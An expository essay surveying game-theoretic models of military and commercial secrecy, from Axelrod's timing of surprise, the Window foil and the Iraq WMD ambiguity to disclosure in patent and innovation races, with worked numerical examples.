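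Mahnken thinks that peacetime is usually a better time to reveal a weapon, because a new one is unlikely to override the political reasons for a conflict that is already under way. But North's expected loss from revealing it in a crisis need not be much higher than in peacetime. Suppose the chance of war has risen to one half, but South has time to remove only a tenth of the capability's value before fighting would begin. If war comes, North loses 10. If the crisis passes, South can finish its countermeasures, and North faces the original peacetime loss of 8. The expected loss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, only slightly more than before, and the danger that the revelation could reduce is far greater. South might not believe the revelation in the middle of a crisis, but that question belongs to the wider theory of crisis bargaining.

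### When to spend a secret

A state that keeps a capability secret still has to decide when to use it. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) treats double agents, broken codes and new weapons as versions of the same problem. Using any of them risks exposing it, so its owner may want to save it for something more important.

Axelrod illustrates this with a die. The figures in the example fit a game in which the number rolled is the number of dollars at stake. You lose that amount on every roll you let pass, and win twice the amount on the one roll when you use your surprise. If you act on the first roll whatever it is, you win $7 on average. If you wait for a 3 or more, the average winning roll is 4.5, which pays $9. You let an average of half a roll pass first, and each roll you let pass loses $1.50 on average, so the expected result is $9 − $0.75 =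 $8.25, the best you can do. Holding out for a 6 loses $3 on average, because you let too many rolls pass.

In real life, a secret may expire while its owner waits, and may survive being used. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, added both possibilities. Their paper is about secret means of getting into a rival's computers, but the mathematics applies more widely. They define four things:

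- The **stakes**, s, are what North could gain by using the capability now. North knows today's stakes, but only the odds of various stakes in future.
- **Persistence**, P, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if North does not use it.
- **Stealth**, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if North does use it.
- The **threshold**, T, is the lowest stakes at which North will act.

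A capability can have high stealth in this sense even if everyone knows about it, as long as the rival can't counter it.

Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average stakes when they do, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The value of the capability, V, is then:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers the years when North acts. It gains G and may still have the capability afterwards. The second part covers the years when it waits. Solving for V gives:

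V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a die decides the stakes each year, persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and w is 0.9. If North acts on a 3 or more, then q is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24) ≈ 5.77. The other thresholds do worse:

| Act when the stakes are at least | Chance of acting each year | Average stakes when acting | Value of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
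| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 |

Waiting for a 3 is barely better than waiting for a 2, but waiting for a 6 loses about half the value. With these numbers, waiting much too long loses far more than acting slightly too early.

The equation also gives a simple rule for any particular year. If North acts, it gets s now and keeps a capability worth wSV on average. If it waits, it has wPV. It should therefore act when:

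s ≥ w(P − S)V

Here the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 ≈ 2.08, so North should wait on a 2 and act on a 3. The gap between persistence and stealth measures how much using the capability shortens its life. If the two are equal, North loses nothing by using it and should act every time.

High persistence therefore raises the threshold, because North loses less by waiting, and high stealth lowers it. If many other people are looking for the same weakness, as with the software flaws that governments hoard, persistence falls and owners have reason to act sooner. They have reason to wait longer when the stakes are occasionally enormous. Suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same persistence and stealth, North should now wait for stakes of at least 8, which means a roll of 4 or higher and an average wait of two years instead of one and a half.

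Even if South, the potential victim, has never seen North use a surprise weapon in minor disputes, North may have one and be saving it for a major dispute. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

Axelrod and Iliev think that China acted too soon in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, during a dispute with Japan. Other countries' dependence on Chinese supplies had high persistence, meaning that it would probably have lasted for years. The cut-off had low stealth, they argue, because Japan, the United States and others then invested in other sources and China could not use the threat in the same way again. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during its trade war with the United States, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production.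 The buyers had learned about their weakness in 2010 but had been slow to fix it. Green and Long emphasize that a rival who knows about a problem may still respond badly, which is why stealth was higher in this case than it looked.

In footnotes to his 1979 article, Axelrod gives a reason to disclose a secret in peacetime. Important events are then years apart, so a secret that faces a constant risk of exposure each *year* may be exposed before the next one. Its owner could instead use it earlier to influence the rival's defence spending and deployment of forces. Mahnken's selective disclosure is one way to do that.

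### The foil strips

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each discovered that aircraft could confuse enemy radar by dropping strips of metal foil, which produced false echoes. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel. Both had tested them by early 1943, and both held them back for fear that the enemy would copy the idea, which would work just as well against their own radar. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, restricted even research on the strips. British commanders argued about Window for more than a year while German radar helped to shoot down their bombers.

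The inequality correctly implies that neither side should have announced its discovery. They were already at war, so the probability of war was 1, and an announcement would have given up the foil's full wartime value for hardly any political gain. But the inequality leaves out the main reason for secrecy, which was that each side feared imitation more than countermeasures. Anyone who picked up a few strips from a field could see how to make more. Allison and Herzog's concern about diffusion therefore fits this case better than the original theory does.

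Britain first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. By then much of the German bomber force was busy elsewhere, and Britain had far more bombers over Germany than Germany had over Britain. Britain would also soon have radar less vulnerable to the strips. It lost only 12 of the 791 bombers it sent that night. The raids on Hamburg over the following days killed tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians.

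This timing roughly fits Axelrod's reasoning. Foil had low stealth, because every use scattered samples over enemy territory, and Britain waited until the stakes were high. The Germans adapted within weeks by relying more on fighters that could find the bombers visually, and later introduced a radar that the existing strips did not jam. In March 1944 they shot down about 95 bombers during a single raid on Nuremberg. But Window remained useful against other radars, so using it did not destroy all its value. The Germans dropped Düppel over Britain too, with less effect because they had fewer bombers left.

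The model can account for copying by subtracting the expected harm from the stakes. In the die example, suppose each use brings North an expected harm of 2 because South learns to do the same. North should then wait for a 4 instead of a 3, and the capability's value falls from 5.77 to 3.26. Much of the British argument was about the size of this harm, which shrank as the German bomber force weakened. It grew for Germany, which had fewer bombers and more cities under attack. By 1943 Germany may have been better off if nobody used foil at all. If so, Göring was trying to keep an idea out of the war rather than saving a weapon for the right moment.

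But the model has only one decision-maker. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that in a fuller version both sides would have such capabilities and learn from each other. Suppose North suspects that South has the same foil and estimates a one-in-four chance each year that South will use it first. If South's first use would end North's advantage, persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With stealth still at 0.4, North should now act at the first opportunity, even on a 1. South may reason the same way, and if each side knows the other is doing so, both have even more reason to hurry.

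Britain and Germany did not race to use foil first, perhaps because neither was sure that the other had thought of it. If the British had known about Düppel, they could no longer have hoped to keep the idea from the Germans. They might still have held back to avoid starting an exchange that would blind both sides' radar, or they might have used foil immediately.

The model also treats the stakes as set by chance. In practice, a government that believes it has a decisive surprise in reserve may take a harder line in a dispute, and a rival that doesn't know about the surprise has no reason to give way.

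## Hidden strength and the risk of war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement. Showing that each side thought war worth the risk doesn't answer this, because a settlement that reflected their chances of winning would have given both more than war.

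Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why rational states go to war, and a secret weapon can give rise to both. First, a state may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Second, the two sides may have a commitment problem, in which both prefer some bargain to war but can't trust each other to keep it.

### An offer that is too low

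Suppose North and South are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they went to war, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Without a secret weapon, North would win half the time, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, and both prefer any division that gives North between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If North has a secret weapon, it would win 80 per cent of the time, so war is worth 0.7 to North and 0.1 to South, and both prefer any division that gives North between 0.7 and 0.9. A peaceful settlement exists in either case, but South has to know whether North has the weapon.

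South doesn't know, and can make only one offer. If it offers 0.7, North always accepts and South keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.4, an ordinary North accepts and South keeps 0.6, but a North with the weapon fights and South ends up with 0.1. Let p be the probability that the weapon exists. South does better with the low offer when:

0.6(1 − p) + 0.1p > 0.3, so p < 0.6

Whenever South thinks the weapon is less than 60 per cent likely to exist, it offers 0.4, and war follows if and only if the weapon exists. The low offer is a rational choice. At a probability of 30 per cent, it is worth 0.45 to South on average, and South accepts a 30 per cent chance of war to get it. A more suspicious South would offer 0.7 and keep the peace, but it would give North more than necessary if North had no weapon.

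North can't solve the problem by announcing that it has the weapon, because an ordinary North would gain 0.3 by making the same announcement. Fearon shows that a statement generally changes neither the offer nor the risk of war if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from Russia, and the Russian warnings that followed had little effect in Berlin.

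A demonstration would convince South, but suppose it would also let South build a cheap countermeasure that cuts North's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. South would then offer only 0.5.

| | North gets | South gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North reveals the weapon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| North conceals it and fights | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Concealing the weapon is rational for North, even though a deal would leave both sides better off. South would give up 0.7 to avoid a war that leaves it with 0.1, and North would settle for slightly more than 0.7. But to get that deal, North would first have to show South the weapon, and South could not credibly promise not to build the countermeasure.

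The result depends partly on South's power to dictate terms. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, North would get 0.6 by revealing the weapon. North would still prefer to hide the weapon, but would reveal it if the countermeasure reduced North's chance of winning by less than 0.1.

In 1904, Japan was in something like North's position. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much its own relatively untested army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the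 plan.

Prejudice might explain Russian overconfidence just as well, since many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. But the British, Japan's allies, had a better idea of its strength, which suggests that a lack of information was at least part of the problem.

*War Is in the Error Term* raises a more general objection. States are uncertain only if both peace and war are possible, so uncertainty can't explain why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't. In the example, South is just as uncertain in the 70 per cent of cases that end peacefully as in the 30 per cent that end in war. The cases differ in whether the weapon exists, which historians can sometimes establish afterwards. The theory can therefore help to explain a past war, even if it could have given South only the odds beforehand.

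### Acting weak

In the autumn of 1950, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding them from American aircraft by day. The American command thought there were no more than about 70,000. On 24 November it launched an offensive that was supposed to end the Korean War by Christmas, but a Chinese counter-attack defeated the offensive. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it is hard to see why it hid the army that might have deterred them.

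Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that a strong state in a crisis has incompatible aims, because it wants its rival to think it strong during negotiations, so that it gets a better deal, but weak if war breaks out, so that the rival fights unprepared. In the model, the state whose strength is secret makes a demand, which its rival accepts or refuses. If the rival refuses, it then decides whether to spend more on the war.

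Suppose North makes the demand and South thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that North has the secret weapon. The countermeasure now costs South 0.1 and is useless against an ordinary North, so it is worth building only if South puts that chance above 50 per cent. In the kind of equilibrium that Slantchev finds most plausible, an ordinary North demands 0.75 of the prize. A North with the weapon demands 0.8 one time in three and otherwise copies the ordinary North. South always accepts a demand for 0.75. It accepts a demand for 0.8 five times in six, and the rest of the time it refuses, builds the countermeasure and fights. A North with the weapon gets an average of 0.75 from either demand.

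When South hears the smaller demand, its estimate of the chance that North has the weapon falls only from 60 to 50 per cent. In the usual theory, a state proves its strength by doing something too costly or risky for a weak state to imitate, and a state that doesn't is probably weak. Here, South learns much less from the missing signal, because North sometimes chooses not to send it even when it has the weapon.

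When surprise is more valuable, a strong North may pretend to be weak less often. If the weapon gave North a 90 per cent chance of winning against an unprepared South, South would build the countermeasure on a weaker suspicion, and a strong North would make the smaller demand only one time in three instead of two. But if war does little enough damage and the smaller demand brings poor enough terms, a strong North may make that demand hoping that South will refuse and fight unprepared.

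Slantchev assumes that South cannot see the weapon but can still prepare after the talks fail. The Korean case fits fairly well. China at one point demanded only that American troops stay south of the 38th parallel, and said that South Korean troops could cross it. American aircraft might also have destroyed a visible Chinese army before it could fight. But historians disagree about what China wanted. Some think it had already decided to fight, in which case it hid its army out of ordinary military caution and gave up no deterrence by doing so.

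### Where the uncertainty comes from

So far, North has had its secret from the start. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) instead considers two states that initially have no private information and must decide how much to arm before they bargain. Meirowitz and Sartori find that in a large class of models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

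Suppose South makes the offer, as in the earlier version, but North can secretly build the weapon, which lowers North's payoff by 0.1. If South were sure that North would not build it, South would offer 0.4. North would then do better by building the weapon and fighting, which would give it 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If South were sure that North would build it, South would offer 0.7, and North could accept without building anything. In equilibrium, North builds the weapon 60 per cent of the time, and South, which can't tell whether North has it, offers 0.7 two times in three and 0.4 otherwise. War breaks out when North has the weapon and South offers 0.4, which happens 20 per cent of the time.

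If South could watch North's factories, North would always build the weapon, South would always offer 0.7 and there would be no war. But North would still average 0.6 and South 0.3, because the extra weapons would use up as much as the avoided wars would have destroyed.

The example assumes that North can't commit to staying unarmed and that South can't observe what it builds. Governments keep the details of their arsenals classified, as the theory predicts, but they would also do so if they merely feared countermeasures.

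### Doubt instead of weapons

Secrecy can leave both sides better off by taking the place of weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) imagine a big power facing a small one that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. The big power may be a hawk, a dove or an opportunist, and the small power doesn't know which. A hawk attacks whether or not the small power is armed, and a dove never attacks. An opportunist would attack a country it knew to be unarmed, but would attack one it knew to be armed only if it thought that country's leader especially dangerous.

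Suppose the chances are 10 per cent for a hawk, 40 per cent for an opportunist and 50 per cent for a dove. An attack costs the small power 1 if it is unarmed and 0.5 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 0.05 and succeeds half the time. If the big power can see the result, a small power without a programme loses 0.5 on average, because both hawks and opportunists attack it. With a programme it loses:

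0.05 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

The small power therefore starts a programme. If the big power can't see the result, success no longer affects the chance of an attack, only the damage. The programme is then worth starting only if the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. If doubt deters enough opportunists to bring the chance down to 20 per cent, the small power loses only 0.2 on average without a programme and does not need one. But if no small power started a programme, opportunists would have no reason for doubt, so in equilibrium some still do.

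The big power gains if this secrecy makes weapons rare enough. But an opportunist must then decide whether to attack without knowing if the other country is armed, so it will sometimes attack an armed country or spare an unarmed one.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that a few leaders of small powers are "crazy" and might, for example, share weapons with terrorists. In their ambiguous equilibrium, a leader who reveals an arsenal looks like one of these and provokes an attack. Without this risk, an armed small power would seem to have every reason to show its weapons, which would start the unravelling that Grossman described. The model also has an equilibrium in which the big power always learns the truth and every small power tries to arm.

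The theory assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that the big power cannot promise to spare a country it finds unarmed. Forgoing inspections has the same effect as that promise, because the big power then can't tell which countries are unarmed.

### Attacking on suspicion

A weapon that doesn't exist yet can also cause a war. Suppose instead that the prize pays out 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes every remaining payment. Everyone knows that North's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 next year. If South fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it waits, North can give it at most this year's payment of 1. From next year, North can limit South to what it would get by fighting then, 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.7 = 2.7, so South attacks now.

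North would gladly promise South more in later years, but nothing would make it keep the promise. This is why Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem. Nobody in the example has private information, and South fears the peace it would have to accept rather than a later attack.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added secrecy to this problem in 2014. In their model, a state can secretly invest in weapons, but the weapons take time to develop, so its rival can attack on suspicion before they are ready.

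Let q be the probability that North has a hidden programme that will deliver the weapon next year. If it has none, peace gives South half of each payment, or 5 in all. If it has one, South gets 0.5 this year and 1.7 afterwards. South attacks when:

4.9 > 5(1 − q) + 2.2q, so q > 0.036

A suspicion of about 4 per cent that North has a programme is enough for South to attack. If each side would lose 1 instead of 0.1 in a war, South would need a suspicion of 27 per cent. The less damaging a war looks, the less evidence South needs and the more likely it is to attack a country that has no programme. The calculation also assumes that an attack would end the threat for good and that North couldn't prove it had no programme, though inspections might help it do so.

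*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to artificial superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. If superintelligence made North certain to win any later war, the threshold in the example would fall to about 2 per cent. But a war between nuclear powers would be far more destructive than the one in the example. If the damage to each side were 3, South would need to think the programme at least two-thirds likely before attacking.

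### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. Baliga and Sjöström think Saddam Hussein was deliberately ambiguous about them in both periods. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

Saddam apparently had Iran mainly in mind as the enemy, a conclusion reached by Charles Duelfer, who led an American search for Iraqi weapons after the invasion, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Duelfer's inspectors also found that many senior Iraqi officers had been unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. After his capture, Saddam told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out, as Asharq Al-Awsat's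 *Saddam’s Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran* reported. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country in Iraq's position, facing one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

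But Iraq had other reasons to be evasive. Saddam told the FBI that inspectors would have shown Iran where to do the most damage, which would explain hiding real vulnerabilities but not faking weapons. Inspections in the late 1990s also threatened to expose the security services that kept him in power. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes leaders who could not get sanctions lifted either by denying their past programmes or by revealing more about them, and who had trouble controlling their subordinates. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of Duelfer's report, concludes that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons. A government with these motives might have looked just as ambiguous without trying to deter anyone.

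Whatever its purpose, the ambiguity did not deter the United States, which said it was attacking because it believed Iraq was armed. Baliga and Sjöström briefly describe a type of big power that would behave this way, leaving an unarmed country alone but attacking one that might be both armed and "crazy". In their main model, they leave this type out and assume that everyone believes the inspectors. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded the following March.

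Debs and Monteiro's theory seems to fit the American side better. In their view, the main American motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme that would have shifted power quickly towards Iraq. But senior American officials were convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons, rather than weighing a small probability that it was, and their conviction needs a separate explanation. They also badly underestimated the cost of governing Iraq after the war, so even a sound calculation would have used a figure that was too low.

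Scholars still disagree about whether fear of Iraqi weapons was the main reason for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which emphasizes the weapons and Iraq's supposed links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that the United States mainly wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the war.

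## Concealing progress in a race to invent

A government or company that learns it is behind in research rarely starts a war over it. It can give up, copy the leader or try harder, and a leader deciding whether to conceal its progress has to guess which its rival will do. Learning that the lead is unbeatable discourages a rival, but one that thinks it can still overtake the leader may work harder. Disclosure can also show that a technology is possible, which helps everyone who had doubted it.

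*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives a recent example of a rival working harder. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. It published a solution on 8 September 2026. OpenAI may have inferred from the rumours that the problem was solvable, that somebody else was about to solve it, or both. A developer who publicly warns that its own technology is dangerous can give rivals the same kind of information.

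### Falling behind and drawing level

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At every moment, each chooses how hard to work, and extra effort gets more expensive the harder it is already working. Suppose the patent is worth 1, making breakthroughs at a rate of e a year costs e²/2 a year, and neither firm minds waiting for its money. If the firms can see each other's progress, Kocourek's equations give these rates of effort:

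| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 30 per cent when its rival gets ahead, while a firm that has one raises its effort by about three-quarters when its rival draws level. Announcing a breakthrough can therefore discourage or spur a rival, depending on how far the rival has got. Drug companies also seem to react in both ways, as they tend to invest less in a field after a strong rival starts early trials there and more after a weak one does.

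Kocourek then lets firms hide their progress or prove it without giving away technical secrets, as SpaceX's launches show what its rockets can do but not how they work. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that doesn't have one. But it spurs on a rival that already has one, and it will spur on the others once they catch up. The firm that reveals its breakthrough also ends up less well informed than its rival, which will now never reveal one of its own.

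In Kocourek's numerical results, firms reveal their progress immediately if research is hard, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they never reveal it. At intermediate difficulty, each firm wants one of them to discourage the other by revealing its progress, but hopes its rival will reveal first. Whatever the difficulty, firms do better on average when they can choose whether to disclose than when disclosure is impossible or compulsory.

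### When the rival has another route

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) describes a race in which a leader has more reason to keep quiet. Two firms are trying to develop a product, such as a vaccine, and only the first to finish gets the reward. They can develop it directly with an old technology, or first research a new one that makes development faster. For COVID-19 vaccines, the old technology was the viral vector and the new one was messenger RNA.

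Let North and South be the two firms. Suppose development succeeds at a rate of 1 a year with the old technology and 2 a year with the new one, and research yields the new technology at a rate of 3.5 a year. Developing with the old technology takes a year on average, while researching the new one and then developing with it takes 1/3.5 + 1/2 ≈ 0.79 years, so both firms begin with research.

Now North finds the new technology, and South learns of it. If South switches to direct development, it beats North with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. If it carries on with research, it must first find the new technology before North finishes, and then win an even race:

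3.5/(3.5 + 2) × 1/2 ≈ 0.32

South therefore drops its research and develops the product with the old technology, a choice Kim and Poggi call the fall-back strategy. North then wins with probability 2/3 (about 0.67), compared with 0.68 if South had known nothing and continued its research.

More generally, suppose South faces a rival that finishes at a rate of d a year. Direct development and research give South the same chance of winning when:

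1/(1 + d) = 3.5/(3.5 + d) × 2/(2 + d), so d = 1.5

South should do research if its rival's rate is below 1.5 and develop directly if the rival is faster. North's rate is 1 with the old technology and 2 with the new one, so South needs to know which North has. If both rates were on the same side of 1.5, South would do the same thing either way, and North would gain nothing by hiding its progress.

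Even if North hides its discovery, South can still guess whether North has the new technology. If firms always hide their discoveries, there is an equilibrium in which both do nothing but research for nearly four months. By then each thinks there is a 58 per cent chance that the other has the technology, and a firm that still lacks it puts only a fifth of its resources into research. The estimate then stays at 58 per cent because, although the rival has had more time to find the technology, it would probably have finished the product by now if it had found it. When South hedges like this, North's chance of winning is only about 0.671, so secrecy gains North hardly anything.

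### Patents, licences and high stakes

Announcing a discovery may be more attractive if North can patent it and sell South a licence. Both firms then use the faster technology, which saves them money by shortening the race. Kim and Poggi assume that North sets the price and South can only accept or refuse. If South refuses, it still wins a third of the time with the old technology, so North must set a price that leaves South at least that well off. North ends up with about two-thirds of the prize, minus its costs.

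Whether North would do better by hiding the discovery depends partly on the law. Suppose South later makes the same discovery and applies for a patent. Under a strong prior-use defence, North can show that it already had the technology and keep using it. Without one, South gets the exclusive rights and North has to buy a licence. Ignoring running costs, concealment would then be worth only:

0.36 + 0.64 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58

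With full prior-use protection, it is worth 0.68. A rule that protects inventors who don't patent therefore makes secrecy safer.

The choice also depends on the size of the prize. Suppose each firm spends 1 a year for as long as the race lasts, the law fully protects prior use, and South expects North to patent any discovery at once. South takes North's silence to mean that North has found nothing, so it keeps doing research. North's expected profits are:

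| Prize | Patent and license | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| 20 | 13.17 | 13.30 |

Licensing saves the same amount of money whatever the prize. Concealment slightly raises North's chance of winning, which matters more when the prize is bigger. Once the prize exceeds 11.5 times the annual cost, North would rather conceal, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which both firms always patent and license. Firms may then patent only some of their discoveries. For certain other rates, Kim and Poggi find an equilibrium in which neither firm ever patents, if the stakes are high enough and the prior-use defence is strong enough.

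With the rates in the example, the product takes 4.7 months on average if the firms share the new technology as soon as one finds it. It takes 5.7 months if they don't share but can see each other's progress, and 5.8 months if they neither share nor see each other's progress. Concealing progress therefore adds little to the delay, nearly all of which comes from not sharing.

Larger prizes can therefore slow innovation, because firms stop sharing their intermediate discoveries when the prize is very large, although nobody enters the race if it is too small. Kim and Poggi conclude that limits on monopoly power might speed up innovation in some industries. Rival governments can seldom license weapons technology to each other, which removes the main reward for disclosure in this model. Without licences, a North with these rates would conceal its discovery whenever the prize was large enough to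 make the race worthwhile.

### Announcing progress to make a rival quit

Some firms announce their progress long before they have anything to sell. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2004) cites a count of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60 per cent of which came out at least six months after the announcement. In December 2002, Boeing announced the concept for the aircraft that became the 787, which it did not expect to enter service until 2008. According to a press release the following month, giving the aircraft a name "signals the company's commitment".

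In Gill's model, a leader has finished the first stage of a project and its rival hasn't. Results from this stage range from 0 to 1, and better results lead on average to a better product. The rival can't see whether the leader is continuing with the project. The leader can show that it is by publishing its results, because publishing has a small cost that it would have no reason to bear if it had given up. But the rival can use what it learns to improve its own work.

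Suppose the second stage costs 0.45, and competition would reduce each firm's revenue to 60 per cent of what it would earn alone. A firm with a result of x expects a product worth (1 + x)/2. If its rival has quit, continuing is worthwhile whatever its result. If its rival is continuing, it should continue only when:

0.6 × (1 + x)/2 ≥ 0.45, so x ≥ 0.5

A rival with a result of 0.3 will therefore quit if it is convinced that the leader will continue. Suppose that publication lets the rival close half the gap between their results. If the leader publishes a result of 0.6, the rival improves to 0.45 and still quits, but if the leader publishes 0.9, the rival improves to 0.6 and stays in. This is why Gill finds that, when competition is weak and costs are moderate, leaders may publish promising results but keep very good ones secret.

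When competition is strong, the rival may quit because it assumes that a silent leader is continuing. Publishing would then only help the rival catch up, so the leader stays silent. The leader also stays silent when the second stage costs little, because nothing it says will make the rival quit.

It is hard to tell how often real announcements are meant for rivals. As Gill notes, a software company may announce a product early so that customers wait for it instead of buying another. Boeing also needed airlines to order its aircraft. These motives could produce the same announcements even if no competitor was ever likely to quit.

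In more recent models, firms may also reveal progress to deter rivals. Ding, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible, which encourages the rival, and that the leader is further ahead, which discourages it. Firms disclose these milestones when the discouragement is stronger.

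The conclusions of these models differ from Kim and Poggi's mainly because a rival in them can save money by slowing down or quitting. In Kim and Poggi's race, somebody always wins, and South spends the same amount each year whatever it does. Information that raises South's chance of winning therefore lowers North's by the same amount. In Gill's and Kocourek's races, a rival that gives up saves the cost of continuing, and the leader gains too. Announcing progress makes sense only if the rival's best response to the news also benefits the leader.

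Even then, the leader must be able to prove its progress without revealing too much, and the rival must not already assume the worst. A government that thinks losing an arms race would be ruinous is unlikely to drop out to save money, so this kind of deterrence is probably less useful against a rival state than against a software company.

### Knowing when to stop

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know the technology is possible. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), two firms don't know whether the first stage of a project can be solved, and they pay to keep trying. A firm that solves it can either disclose the solution for a reward, letting both firms start on the second stage, or keep it secret and work on the second stage alone.

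Firms disclose early successes, keep later ones secret, and quit if they haven't succeeded after a long enough time. Suppose both start out thinking there is an even chance that the first stage is solvable, and that each would solve it at a rate of 1 a year if it is. After six months in which neither has announced anything, and in which both would have announced a success, their estimate falls to:

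0.5e⁻¹ / (0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ 0.27

As the estimate falls, both firms get closer to quitting. A firm that succeeds at this point knows the problem is solvable, but it can say nothing and hope that its rival soon gives up. Early on, the rival is unlikely to quit for some time and may find the solution itself, so disclosing and collecting the reward is safer. In the model, this reward has to be fairly large, because otherwise firms would have little reason ever to disclose.

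Competition can make a research project less likely to succeed. If its first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, each of two firms may quit early for fear that the other is ahead. Song and Zhao suggest that a defence ministry might sometimes do better to give a crucial project to a single firm.

*Preemption Games with Private Information*, by Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), concerns firms whose progress changes over time and stays secret. A firm that waits may have a better invention to patent, but a rival may patent first. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that firms are likely to duplicate one another's work early in the race and to pre-empt one another later. They also find that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure, because they increase the reward both for patenting today and for waiting to patent a more valuable invention.

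### The cost of duplicated work

Secrecy wastes effort when firms keep looking for something that a rival has already found. In Kim and Poggi's example, South wastes effort this way whenever it continues its research after North has succeeded. Secrecy can also lead firms to pursue approaches that a rival already knows don't work. Akcigit and Liu (2013) point out in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that firms don't reveal their dead ends because they benefit when competitors go in the wrong direction.

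Drug companies seem to consider competition when deciding what to report. Kao (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13 per cent less likely to report the results of its clinical trials. In 2007 the United States passed a law requiring drug companies to disclose more about their trials, including failures. PHBS's *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2026), a business school's summary of research on the law, reports that firms repeated less of each other's trial and error but also innovated less. Some of the lost projects may have been pointless duplicates, but firms may also have dropped worthwhile ones because they could no longer keep the results to themselves.

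Sharing failures may bring little benefit if the race itself is wasteful. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms deciding when to invest in a project that may be bad. Suppose a good project pays 1 to the first firm that invests, investing costs 0.8, and there is an even chance that the project is good. While they wait, each of two firms runs tests that would expose a bad project at a rate of 1 a year. If they share any failures, they will be 80 per cent confident that the project is good after about eight months without one. At that point investing only breaks even on average, but one firm invests immediately because waiting any longer would let the other go first.

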